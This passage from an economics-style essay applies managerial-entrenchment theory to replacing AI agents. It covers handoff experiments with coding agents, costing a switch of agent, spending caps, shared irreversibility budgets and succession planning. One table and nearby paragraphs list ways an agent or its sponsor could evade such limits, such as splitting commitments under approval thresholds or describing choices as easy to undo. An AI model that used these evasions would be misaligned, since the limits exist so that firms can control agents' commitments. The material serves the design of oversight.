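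About 2 percent of the chief executives in his data lost their jobs involuntarily each year between 1970 and 2006. According to Knowledge at Wharton, his university's business journal, the model explains this low rate only if each dismissal costs about $1.3 billion. Around $300 million of this is a real cost to the company, from severance pay, recruitment fees and the disruption of a new team taking over. The other $1 billion is a cost that only the directors feel, perhaps because the chief executive is a friend or a business ally. Without the directors' cost, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13 percent of chief executives a year and that the companies' value would see a one-time rise of 3 percent.

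In terms of Shleifer and Vishny's model, the $300 million is a handover cost and the $1 billion is an estimate of *C*, the shortfall that a lenient board tolerates. Neither is the replacement gap, and both figures are rough. Taylor's own summary gives only a lower limit of $200 million for the total, though it also attributes most of that total to entrenchment. In the larger half of the S&P 500, the extra $1 billion disappears altogether.

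The inferred cost also depends on counting dismissals correctly. Companies often let a chief executive they are pushing out announce his retirement six months ahead or move to another post. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011) explains that Taylor's method does not count these as dismissals. If boards push out more people than the 2 percent counted, they are less lenient than the model implies. Taylor adds that some entrenchment may be worthwhile if it helps to attract talented people.

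A high switching cost also hurts a company in years when it makes no change, because the company keeps a poorly matched manager. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, estimates that switching costs lower the value of the median firm by 4.8 percent, four times the figure from a simpler estimate.

### Stopping one agent and starting another

A firm can test replacing an AI agent without waiting for an accident. It can stop the agent, copy its files, let another model carry on from the copy, and then repeat the process with different notes. Two studies from 2026 did this with agents that write software, using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects with tests that check whether a proposed change works.

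KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 tasks that would each take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test, and, if a test failed, after its first attempt to respond. This produced 181 interrupted jobs. The successor always received the task description and the files. In some runs it received nothing else, and in others it also received a complete log of Qwen's work, a prose summary, or notes under fixed headings such as what had changed and what was still uncertain.

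The successors were a fresh copy of Qwen and two other open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2. The table shows how many of the 181 jobs each one solved and how many events the median run took. An event is one action by the model or one response from a tool.

| Successor | Measure | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
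| | Events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| | Events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| | Events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

Knowing what the previous agent had done saved the successor a lot of work. The full log cut the number of events by more than half, and the shorter notes cut it by 20 to 46 percent. The models read 42 to 63 percent less text, even though the log made the first prompt about twelve times as long. The figures leave out the work of writing the notes. Success improved less, and for Qwen and Gemma, the gains from either kind of notes were small enough to be chance.

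The overall success rates make taking over look easier than it was, because in 61 of the 181 jobs Qwen's code already worked and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 jobs that Qwen had left unfinished, successors given only the files solved between 14 and 24 percent. The best form of handover raised this to between 24 and 28 percent.

Taking over was hardest when Qwen had tried something, failed and begun to correct it. The files contained the new code but didn't record which test had failed or why the code had changed, so a successor without notes had to work that out again. Notes sometimes misled successors, either because they left out the exact test command or because they gave a mistaken explanation that the successor trusted.

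These results are relevant to entrenchment because they include the comparison between models that the earlier study of agents' code lacked. The fresh copy of Qwen needed 99 events to continue from the files and only 41 with the log. A large part of the extra work in the handover therefore came from losing the record of what had been done, even when the model stayed the same.

KC and Budathoki also had all three models start the tasks and compared how Devstral continued each one's work. Working from the files alone, Devstral needed a median of 173 events to continue its own work, 175 to continue Qwen's and 179 to continue Gemma's. This counts against the worry that a model's code, like the secretary's filing system, is hard for others to take over. The comparison is loose because the three models were at different stages when they were interrupted, and it measures only effort.

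The full log also narrowed Qwen's lead over Devstral in solve rate, from 12 points with only the files to 3 points. The summaries and structured notes that Qwen wrote, however, helped Qwen somewhat more than they helped Gemma. The difference was only about six jobs, but it is a reason to test an agent's notes on a different model before relying on them.

### When the successor is much better, or much worse

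The three models in that experiment were of similar size. A firm that replaces an agent usually wants a better one, but may sometimes want a cheaper one. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied both cases in *The Handoff Tax*, using two pairs of commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol. They ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and switched models after a set number of steps, testing seven switch points for each level of difficulty. The study took 58,000 runs. Working alone, the starting model finished about 5 percent of the tasks by the earliest switch point and about half by the latest. The successor always kept the edited files, but the information it received about the earlier work varied.

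The table shows the results when the cheaper model started a task and the stronger one took over. It includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch, and averages over the seven points.

| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model throughout | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model throughout | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
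| Takeover with full log | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Takeover with the outgoing model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Takeover with files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Discard the work and start again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Replacing the weaker model improved the results in every case, so the weaker model was not entrenched in the sense of being the best choice for finishing its own work. But the stronger model did much worse when it took over partway than it would have done from the start. With the full log, it made up less than half of the difference between the two models. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and letting Opus start again would have been cheaper and better than having Opus continue it.

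The log was expensive because the model rereads it at every step. Each step Opus took with the full log cost 2.2 times as much as a step with a summary. The log also seems to have misled the stronger model, since removing it raised the success rate by about 3 points for Claude and 12 for GPT. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work barely helped.

The log became valuable when a stronger model started the task and a cheaper, weaker one took over. Haiku solved 65.6 percent of the tasks with Opus's log, 60.9 percent with only the files, and 54.6 percent working alone. Luna solved 81.0 percent with Sol's log and 75.4 percent without it. A weaker successor without the log had to work things out again, and took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as one with a summary.

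KC and Budathoki found that the log helped every successor, whereas Ganz and colleagues found that a log from a weaker model held a stronger one back. The models' relative strength is the most likely reason for the difference, though the studies also used different software to run the agents. A firm upgrading its agent should test the new model with and without the old one's log.

The share a successor recovers also depends on the kind of work. When Ganz and colleagues tested conversations in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time, a stronger Claude successor with a full record of the conversation recovered 86 percent of the difference between the models. In a test of difficult web searches, the stronger GPT model recovered almost all of the difference, but still cost more than if it had started again.

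### What short coding tasks leave out

An agent that has worked in a firm for a year leaves its successor more than an hour's half-finished code. The successor also has to work with stored notes about particular customers, instructions that staff have adjusted dozens of times, and exceptions that nobody wrote down. The interrupted models had accumulated none of this, so the coding results probably understate handover cost. They also give little evidence of how quickly that cost fades.

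Starting again worked well for Opus, and discarding an hour of Haiku's edits costs a few cents. A firm also can rarely start again, because it can't discard a year of customer records.

Staff also adapt to an agent. They learn how to phrase requests and which answers to check, so they may do worse for a few weeks after switching to a better model. A coding benchmark involves no staff, so it doesn't measure this drop. It also doesn't measure the skill that employees lose the longer an agent does their work, which makes them a worse alternative to it. If the firm's fallback is its own employees, it can only learn how well they would do by having them do some of the work.

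Finally, a benchmark task ends when the tests pass or the agent gives up. If a successor does worse on it, nobody can tell whether it would have caught up by the tenth task or stayed behind. A firm needs to know this because a temporary shortfall and a permanent one can look the same in the first week but cost very different amounts over a year.

### Estimating the gap for one agent

The replacement gap in the railroad model is a lasting difference, and a firm replacing an AI agent should add the handover cost to it. Let *H* be the handover cost, *d* the amount by which the incumbent is better each week once the successor has settled in, and *T* the number of weeks until the firm expects to reconsider. Then

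replacement gap = H + d × T

If the successor is eventually better, *d* is negative, and the gains over a long enough period will exceed any handover cost. A firm can estimate *H* and *d* as follows.

1. Name the alternative, whether it is another model, another vendor's product or the firm's own staff.
2. Copy the files, records and tools as they stand, and give the alternative only what it would really receive.
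3. Give both the same work, in proportion to the mix of easy and hard cases the firm really has. If customers would react to the difference, send each one a random share of live work instead.
4. Continue until the alternative's results stop improving, and put a cost on errors and staff time each week.
5. Run a fresh copy of the incumbent's model without its notes alongside them.
6. Treat the shortfall that fades as handover cost and the difference that remains as *d*, then add the one-off costs of the move.

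If a firm randomly chooses which work the alternative takes over and when, it avoids a difficulty boards have with dismissals, which tend to follow a run of bad results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wholesaler has an AI agent that matches 10,000 supplier invoices a week to orders. The wholesaler pays the vendor $4,000 a week and spends $10 of staff time correcting each invoice the agent gets wrong. The agent gets 4 percent wrong, so it costs $8,000 a week in total. A competing model would cost $3,000 a week. The wholesaler runs copies of its invoices through both, which works because suppliers don't know who matched them.

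| Weekly cost | Incumbent | Incumbent's model without its notes | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $19,000 |
| Week 2 | $8,000 | $11,000 | $13,000 |
| Week 3 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Week 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Week 5 onwards | $8,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

After a one-week trial, the wholesaler would conclude that the alternative costs $11,000 a week more than the incumbent. By the fifth week the alternative has settled and costs $2,000 a week less, so *d* is −$2,000. Its first four weeks cost $26,000 more in total than four weeks at that settled level. Reconnecting the accounting software and rewriting the instructions costs another $30,000, and extra checking by staff costs $14,000, so the handover cost is $70,000.

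If the wholesaler expects to review its choice again in six months, switching saves 26 × $2,000 = $52,000 and costs $70,000, so the replacement gap is $18,000 and it should keep the incumbent. Over a full year, switching saves $104,000 and the gap is −$34,000, so it should switch. Switching breaks even at 35 weeks. Because new models appear every few months, the firm's guess about how long it will keep the replacement can affect the decision as much as anything it measures.

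The trial has to be large enough to detect the alternative's eventual advantage, which includes a fall in the error rate from 4 to 3 percent. This fall would be clear with 10,000 invoices a week, but with only 200 the difference could easily be luck.

The middle column shows that without its notes, even the incumbent's own model costs an extra $11,000 before it catches up, so much of the $26,000 handover cost probably comes from losing the notes. The wholesaler can then give the notes to the alternative and repeat the trial. If the alternative's early errors fall sharply, the notes are useful to any successor. If the notes help only the incumbent's model, they resemble the secretary's files, and the later discussion of preparing a successor covers what can be done about them.

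The same figures can be used to check whether the manager in charge is being lenient. If she expects to keep the next agent for a year and still refuses to switch, she is giving up $104,000 to avoid a handover that costs $70,000. The $34,000 difference corresponds to the part of Taylor's estimated cost that only the directors feel. She may like the agent she has, or dread the four bad weeks, which she would have to get through while the firm kept the savings.

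## Limiting what the incumbent can commit the firm to

The wholesaler's agent gradually became expensive to replace as it and the staff around it added notes, instructions and connections. By the time anyone measured the handover cost, the firm had already made the choices that caused it. A firm can instead limit in advance how much the incumbent may build. Judging each addition on its merits would be better, but that takes a reviewer who knows about as much as the proposer. Shleifer and Vishny expect firms without such a reviewer to use simple rules that make entrenchment harder, even though these rules will also stop some good projects.

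### Budgets, hurdle rates and delay

The most common rule is capital rationing, in which head office gives each division a fixed budget smaller than the division would choose. A board can ration its chief executive in the same way. Head offices also often set the hurdle rate, the minimum expected yearly return for a project, above the company's cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Shleifer and Vishny found both practices hard to explain unless division managers were distorting the choice of projects.

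Suppose the railroad's board doesn't know that $100 million is the right amount to spend on track, so it guesses a limit. The chief executive, who owns 5 percent of the shares and wants to spend $190 million, spends up to the limit.

| $ millions | Cap of 60 | Best investment | Cap of 120 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 60 | 100 | 120 | 190 |
| Value before pay | 95 | 100 | 99 | 86 |
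| Replacement gap | 31 | 40 | 44 | 55 |
| Value after pay | 92 | 96 | 95 | 80 |

Any cap between about $38 million and $190 million leaves the railroad worth more than no cap would. Near the best amount, the last few million dollars of track earn roughly what they cost, so a moderate error in either direction loses little. A cap adds more value when the manager has less reason to restrain himself. The manager who owned 2 percent would have spent $392 million and left a railroad worth $4 million before pay, but under either cap his railroad is worth as much as in the table. For the executive on a fixed salary, who would have stopped at $100 million without a cap, the lower cap loses $5 million and the higher one changes nothing.

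A hurdle rate is less reliable than a cap because it depends on the manager's forecasts. Suppose the chief executive overstates every return by 38 percent. The last million of his $190 million then appears to break even, though it earns only about $725,000. If the board demands $1.20 of forecast earnings for every dollar, he can get only $132 million approved, and the railroad is worth $98 million. But he can get more approved by exaggerating more, whereas his forecasts don't affect a cap. Shleifer and Vishny therefore see rationing partly as a way to avoid lobbying over each project.

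Rationing also slows investment, so the board can look at results before it releases more money. If the board releases $40 million at a time, the first three instalments add $126 million, $52 million and $40 million to the railroad's lifetime earnings, and the fourth adds only $34 million. A board that noticed this and stopped would have a railroad worth $93 million. But the board would have to judge lifetime earnings from a year or two of traffic.

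### Why companies ask for so much

Surveys show that companies set high hurdle rates. Poterba and Summers surveyed the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies in the autumn of 1990 for *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995). The executives reported an average hurdle rate of 12.2 percent after inflation, well above what shareholders had typically earned.

Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, matched the answers of 127 chief financial officers to their companies' accounts. Love (2017) reports in *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* that the average company required a 15 percent return on a new project, even though its capital cost about 8 percent. Such a company would turn down a project that returned 12 percent, although its shareholders would gain from it.

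Jagannathan and colleagues attribute the margin mainly to a shortage of managers. A talented employee who runs one project can't run another at the same time, and senior executives can follow only so many, so a company waits for projects good enough to justify their time. Companies that reported this kind of constraint added a larger margin to their cost of capital. Those short of money added a smaller one, and those with the most cash had the highest rates.

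Entrenchment could explain the cash result too, since Shleifer and Vishny predicted that even companies with plenty of money would ration it. A survey is also a poor way to learn whether head office distrusts its division managers. Some companies may have a different conflict of interest. *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Mante, 2017) summarises the finding that the largest margins came from companies exposed to high risks of their own, rather than market-wide ones. Shareholders can spread such risks across many companies, but a manager can't, so he may turn down good projects because a failure would hurt his reputation. The surveys are therefore good evidence that companies use high rates, but weak evidence that they do so to prevent entrenchment.

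A crude rule can also lead a firm to invest too little. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the discount rates that about 3,000 companies mentioned on conference calls with analysts. When a company raised its rate, it invested less the following year. Most companies changed their rate less than once in five years, although most revised their estimate of their cost of capital every year. As the cost of capital fell, the average gap between it and the discount rate at American companies grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. Gormsen and Huber attribute much of the shortfall in American investment to this gap. On a standard model, the shortfall had reached 20 percent of the capital stock by 2019. A firm that sets a limit should therefore also set a date to review it.

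### Debt as a limit the board can't lift

A board that sets a cap can also raise it, and the manager will ask it to. Debt is harder to relax because the lenders are outside the company. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, considers the cash a company has left after funding every project worth its cost. Managers can promise to pay this out as dividends but cut them later. If the company instead borrows heavily and gives the proceeds to its shareholders, its managers must make the interest payments or risk bankruptcy court. If the railroad had $190 million in cash and owed $90 million of it to lenders, the chief executive would have $100 million to spend.

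Jensen's main case is the oil industry, where prices rose tenfold after 1973. By the late 1970s the companies were rich in cash but had too much capacity. They kept exploring, and by one estimate got back less than 60 to 90 cents on the dollar. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen also cites studies in which share prices rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days when companies replaced shares with debt, and fell by 9.9 percent when they did the reverse. Lower taxes on debt explain part of this. Jensen thought debt would do little for a fast-growing company, which has no spare cash and must regularly persuade investors to supply more. He also acknowledged that debt makes bankruptcy more likely.

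Managers might even choose this restraint. In a model by Zwiebel (1996), *Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment*, they borrow to make their promise not to build empires credible, which helps them avoid a takeover. Wang (2011), in *When Managers Can't Commit*, adds managers who are hard to replace to Zwiebel's model and finds that the more able ones will renegotiate with the lender, so only the less able can use debt to fend off a takeover. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff, in a paper with the same main title as Zwiebel's, found that entrenched managers issue less debt than shareholders would want. Debt is therefore least dependable for managers like the railroad's chief executive, who would be expensive to lose.

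An AI agent has no debt to restrain it, but a firm can get a similar benefit by giving control of the agent's limits to somebody who gains nothing from raising them. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, show what can happen otherwise. In their model, a division manager can gain bargaining power through unproductive work, for instance by making the accounts so opaque that a successor would struggle to understand them. The chief executive has to offer him something to stay, and because she cares less about the shareholders' money than about her own, she offers him a bigger investment budget instead of cash. The budget that should have restrained him therefore becomes part of his pay. An employee who depends on an AI agent and also sets its limits is in much the same position as that chief executive.

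### Making a division harder to sell

A spending limit won't prevent a manager from also entrenching herself by making an asset worth less to other people. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006), in *Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts*, model a division manager who suffers if the company sells her division. With some effort she can lower its sale price, perhaps by changing its mix of assets.

Suppose a buyer would pay $60 million for the division, or $45 million once she has done this. If the division is worth $50 million to the company, the board would sell it at $60 million but keep it at $45 million, so her effort saves her job and costs the company $10 million. She has no reason to make that effort if the division is worth $40 million, because the board would sell at either price, or if it is worth $65 million, because the board would keep it at either price.

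Ties between a division and the rest of the company can turn a clear decision to sell it into a close one. Suppose the division worth $40 million merges with another business, and the combination adds $8 million in value. The board would now keep it rather than sell at $45 million, so the manager has a reason to lower the price from $60 million. The company ends up with a division worth $48 million that it could have sold for $60 million. Fulghieri and Hodrick offer a theory without testing it, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the manager being human.

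A firm's decision to replace an AI agent is often close. The wholesaler would have gained $34,000 by switching for a year, so extra handover costs slightly above that would have kept the incumbent in place. New commitments therefore deserve the most attention shortly before a contract renewal, or when a competing model is only a little better. Connecting the agent to more of the firm's systems can have the same effect as the merger, because it makes the agent both more useful and harder to give up.

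A spending limit also doesn't cover a manager's personal promises, which entrench him more than written contracts do because they lapse when he leaves. With an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is an undocumented interface. For example, the billing program may work only because the agent always puts the customer's number in the third column. Once someone documents this convention and adds a test for it, any successor can follow it.

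### A running budget for small commitments

The simplest limit on an agent is a threshold above which a person must approve each commitment. But agents work in small steps. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to popular public projects. Only 1.3 percent added a new dependency, an outside package the program needs to run, so a person could review all of those additions with little effort. A rule covering every proposal that imported outside code would have applied to 21.8 percent.

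A check for new dependencies would miss most of what ties a firm to a vendor, because a file that uses a service the firm already pays for, or saves records in that vendor's format, often adds no dependency. Ordinary software tests won't reveal these ties either. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of coding agents check whether the program works, not whether the agent added something unnecessary. In its sample of 117,062 dependency changes, people's choices improved security on balance, while agents' choices made it slightly worse.

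Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose adding up the commitments that a firm's agents make. They simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a firm willing to risk $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order was within its limit, but the firm exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48.

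The agents then shared one budget. For each order, software outside their control charged the budget for the loss that would probably remain if the firm tried to undo the order, and it refused any order that would overdraw the budget. The firm stayed within its loss tolerance in every run. Halting the agents once losses had reached the limit worked less well, because the orders had already gone out. With that method, the firm lost 2.2 times what it would tolerate when news of the losses arrived late.

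The same method could limit dependence if each choice were charged at the cost of undoing it. The retailer's agent wanted 40 files to call its vendor's queue directly, which would have cost $200,000 to undo, or $5,000 a file. A rule requiring approval for any change that would cost more than $10,000 to undo would let every file through, but a running budget of $60,000 would stop the agent after the twelfth. The retailer could then route all 40 files through the single module, which would bring the cost of moving down to $50,000, within the budget.

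Such a budget should cover data formats, proprietary services and undocumented interfaces, but not plain-text notes and scripts that any model can maintain. The charge for a data format should rise as records accumulate, because converting a million of them costs more than converting a thousand. A firm should also total its commitments to each vendor, since a price rise affects all of them at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard such linked losses as the hardest part of setting the charges.

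### What the limits cost, and how to get round them

All of these limits delay some useful work, and an agent or its sponsor (the employee who wants its work approved) can evade any of them.

| Limit | What it delays | How to get round it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above a set size | Large commitments | Split one commitment into several | Many commitments just under the threshold |
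| Total budget for a period | Whatever comes after the money runs out | Charge another team, or spend on both sides of the reset date | Totals by vendor across teams and periods |
| Hurdle rate | Projects that pay off slowly | Inflate the forecast savings | Forecasts compared with results |
| Release in stages | Every project, by at least one review | Do the profitable part first | Returns that fall sharply after the first stage |
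| Running budget for hard-to-reverse choices | Work that needs new commitments | Describe a choice as easy to undo | A trial replacement that costs more than the recorded total |

In the purchasing simulation, the shared budget let routine orders through but allowed only 14 percent of the orders that followed the price alert. If the price was about to rise, the firm missed most of its chance to buy early. A firm with many requests for exceptions can also run out of people to judge them, which is why *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) counts human attention as a budget alongside money and risk. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that stopping an agent abruptly can throw away plans and knowledge it has built up. A successor would then face half-finished work, which the handover experiments found expensive to take over, so a warning before the budget runs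 out is better than a sudden stop.

A high hurdle rate can even increase dependence. Suppose the retailer estimates a 20 percent chance that it will leave its vendor in three years. The module costs an extra $20,000 now and would save $150,000 on leaving, so the expected saving is $30,000. At an 8 percent rate, that saving is worth about $24,000 today, and the retailer should build the module. At 15 percent, it is worth slightly less than $20,000, and the retailer would not build it. Firms should therefore apply only the ordinary cost of capital to spending that makes the incumbent easier to replace.

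Splitting a large commitment into small ones gets around a threshold on each commitment, but not a limit on their total. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler broke a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, all of it passed the individual limits, while a shared budget allowed only $459,000 however finely they divided it. Small commitments alone are not a sign of evasion, since agents work in small steps anyway. With a $10,000 threshold, it would be much more suspicious to find sixty commitments between $9,000 and $10,000 and only five between $10,000 and $11,000.

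False descriptions of commitments can distort the running budget, so neither the agent nor its sponsor should set the charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software charges anything it can't classify at the highest rate that might apply. A firm can also check its running total against the replacement cost estimated in a trial. The wholesaler estimated from its trial that reconnecting the accounting software and rewriting the instructions would cost $30,000. If its running total for those items had been $10,000, the budget would have missed $20,000 because some commitments had been left out or priced too low.

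## Preparing a successor

Budgets and caps slow the growth of the replacement gap. A firm can also shrink the gap by making the alternative better at the job. If the railroad's board trained the alternative manager until her ability rose from 8 to 9, the chief executive would spend about $142 million on track instead of $190 million, and his pay would fall from $5.5 million to $2.4 million. The railroad would be worth $94 million after pay instead of $80 million, even if she never took over. Boards usually treat succession planning as insurance against a sudden departure, but it also weakens the incumbent's bargaining position.

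### Four ways to have somebody ready

The simplest plan names an emergency replacement, who would run the company while the board looks for a permanent chief executive. J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, had no replacement lined up in May 2018 when its chief executive left. A committee took over, and the share price fell 6 percent in a day, according to McConnell and Qi (2022), in *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?*

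Other boards groom an insider. In a relay succession, the board picks a successor, who works alongside the chief executive before taking over. In a horse race, several executives compete for the job. The contest lets the board compare them, but the losers may leave.

A board can also search outside the company, but this takes time, and the people it wants may say no. Ken Lewis, the chief executive of Bank of America, surprised his board in September 2009 by announcing he would retire by the end of the year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does CEO Succession Planning Matter?* (2016) reports that several candidates turned the job down and the board missed its deadlines. The board named Brian Moynihan only days before Lewis left.

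Most written plans are procedures that cover several of these routes at once. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, read the plans described in American companies' regulatory filings. The typical plan lists the steps and the roles of the directors, the chief executive and outside recruiters. None of the plans named a candidate or a level of performance that would trigger a dismissal. First Bancorp's plan had five steps: decide what leaders the strategy needs, define the skills required, rate current employees against them, coach the most promising, and track their progress.

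### Companies with and without plans

Large, complicated companies are the most likely to groom an insider, probably because an outsider would take longer to learn the business. *Organizational Complexity and Succession Planning* (Naveen, 2006) found that grooming was related to a company's size, diversification and industry structure. Companies that groomed heirs had more inside and voluntary successions and fewer forced ones. Naveen counted a company as grooming an heir if it had a president or chief operating officer younger than the chief executive. This measure is easy to observe, but a younger president is not always an heir.

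Cvijanović and colleagues studied succession plans directly. They started with 3,280 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2010, of which only 12.9 percent followed a plan, and matched 427 planned changes with 1,103 unplanned ones at similar companies in the same industry and year. Companies with plans were 6.6 percentage points less likely to have forced the chief executive out (the average was 28 percent) and 7.1 points less likely to appoint an interim successor (the average was 20 percent). Their share prices were steadier in the following year, and their new chief executives tended to last longer. Companies with plans were no more likely to promote an insider.

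The result for forced departures should be read with some caution. Cvijanović and colleagues counted a change as planned only if the company had disclosed a plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change. A board that has just dismissed its chief executive in a crisis may be less inclined to mention its plan, which would make planned changes look less disruptive than they were.

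Whether a succession plan makes a board more willing to dismiss a poor performer matters more for entrenchment. At companies with plans, dismissals were related to performance both before and after 2006, when new rules required companies to disclose more about the targets behind executive pay. At companies without plans, the relationship strengthened only after the new rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (2024) similarly reports that insiders appointed under a plan were more likely to lose their jobs over poor performance than chief executives appointed without one or hired from outside. Both results fit the idea that a board with a known replacement tolerates a smaller shortfall, which in Shleifer and Vishny's model means a lower *C*. But the plans may not be the cause, since attentive boards may both plan ahead and dismiss poor performers.

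A change in official guidance provides a better test because it put pressure on companies that had not chosen to plan. Until 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, let them leave shareholder proposals about succession planning out of their annual meeting documents because it regarded hiring and firing as ordinary business. The SEC's staff bulletin *Shareholder Proposals* (27 October 2009) reversed this position because a vacancy at the top can harm the whole company.

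Shareholders made little use of the opening. McConnell and Qi count only 25 such proposals at 1,500 large companies between 1998 and 2013, and shareholders soundly defeated all that came to a vote. Boards responded anyway, and the share of companies that mentioned succession planning in their meeting documents rose from 29 percent in 2009 to 38 percent in 2010 and 53 percent in 2016.

McConnell and Qi used share prices to judge whether succession planning was worthwhile. When companies first disclosed a plan in depth, their shares rose by an average of 0.55 percent more than expected over three days. Most of these companies had chosen to plan, so planning probably suited them. In the days around the SEC's announcement, however, the shares of companies that had never disclosed a plan fell on average. McConnell and Qi conclude that planning adds value at large, stable companies with several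 lines of business and reduces it at small, simple, volatile ones. They also object to judging plans only when a chief executive leaves, because this ignores the cost of setting them up. Their own test depends heavily on one date, and other news that week may have affected small companies differently.

Hambrick and Lee (2025) similarly argue in *A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment* that a combination of unfavourable conditions can make planning a poor investment, so a board without a plan isn't necessarily negligent.

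The pressure from the SEC may soon disappear. Its staff stopped ruling on disputes over shareholder proposals in August 2026, as Grannis, Mainoo and Ho (2026) explain in *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*. In September, the SEC proposed leaving the regulation of shareholder proposals to state law and company rules (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). No state currently requires companies to publish such proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

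### Why an incumbent may hold back an heir

The railroad's chief executive would lose money by training his successor. His pay would fall by $3.1 million, while his 5 percent stake would gain only $0.7 million in value. He could protect himself by promoting weak deputies, keeping a promising one away from the board, or dealing with the largest customers himself. The board can't easily tell these moves from ordinary management, because a chief executive has to decide who works on what.

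The evidence that managers do this is indirect. Cvijanović and colleagues found that a company was less likely to have a succession plan if its chief executive had served for a long time or owned more of its shares, and more likely if it had more independent directors. Boards also depend on the incumbent's help. In 57 percent of the changes of chief executive, the departing one stayed on in another role during the transition.

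Lower in the company, the incumbent may be the only person who knows how something works. Feinstein and Stein argued in 1988 that a firm may keep more employees than the work requires to protect itself from people who exploit such a position. Suppose that only one employee understands the payroll system, that losing her would cost the firm $200,000, and that she can obtain half of this in extra pay. If a colleague spends $16,000 worth of time each year learning the system, and this reduces the loss to $40,000, the extra pay she can obtain falls from $100,000 to $20,000. The colleague may never run the payroll, so an efficiency review might recommend ending the arrangement. The arrangement also works only if he learns the system by using it, since otherwise she decides what to teach him.

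### Why a new strategy often needs a new manager

An incumbent can be costly to replace even if the successor is just as capable. In *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia*, Casamatta and Guembel (2007) model a manager who chooses a long-term strategy and then works to make it succeed. In the model, able managers choose good strategies. Only a good strategy can produce high profits, and it also needs some luck and effort, which the board can't observe. One year of high profits therefore proves that the manager chose well.

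Suppose the first year goes badly, and the board now thinks the strategy has a 40 percent chance of being good. Hard work would raise a good strategy's chance of success from 30 to 80 percent, and would cost the manager the equivalent of $1 million in effort. It therefore raises the overall chance of success by 20 percentage points, so a newly hired manager needs a bonus of $5 million to make the work worthwhile. Success would also clear the incumbent's name, and if that is worth $1.5 million to him, a bonus of $3.5 million is enough. The board therefore keeps him after a bad year, and since he can foresee this, the threat of dismissal does little to make him work in the first year.

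A manager's incentives reverse if the board abandons his strategy, because the new strategy's failure would suggest that he had been right. Casamatta and Guembel conclude that a firm that changes its strategy will also change its manager. Since a new manager costs more, a board may keep a strategy it knows is worse.

Casamatta and Guembel's example is DaimlerChrysler, which kept Jürgen Schrempp through years of poor results after the merger he had arranged in 1998. When the board abandoned his plan for a worldwide car company, it also replaced him with Dieter Zetsche. Casamatta and Guembel admit that Zetsche's record of cutting costs at Chrysler was probably part of the reason. Their model explains why boards tend to change strategy and managers together, but one company's case can't show that reputation was the cause.

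### A standby model

Preparing a successor is much easier when the successor is an AI model. A second model costs little to keep available, and it doesn't resign when the firm passes it over. The incumbent can't sideline it by assigning it to a distant office. The firm can also have five candidates compete on last month's real work without losing the four it doesn't choose.

Trials on past work can be misleading if the incumbent's notes were written after that work, because the notes may contain the answers. For example, a note that a certain supplier always invoices in euros makes last month's invoices from that supplier easy to process. The firm should freeze the notes at some date and test the successor on work that arrived later.

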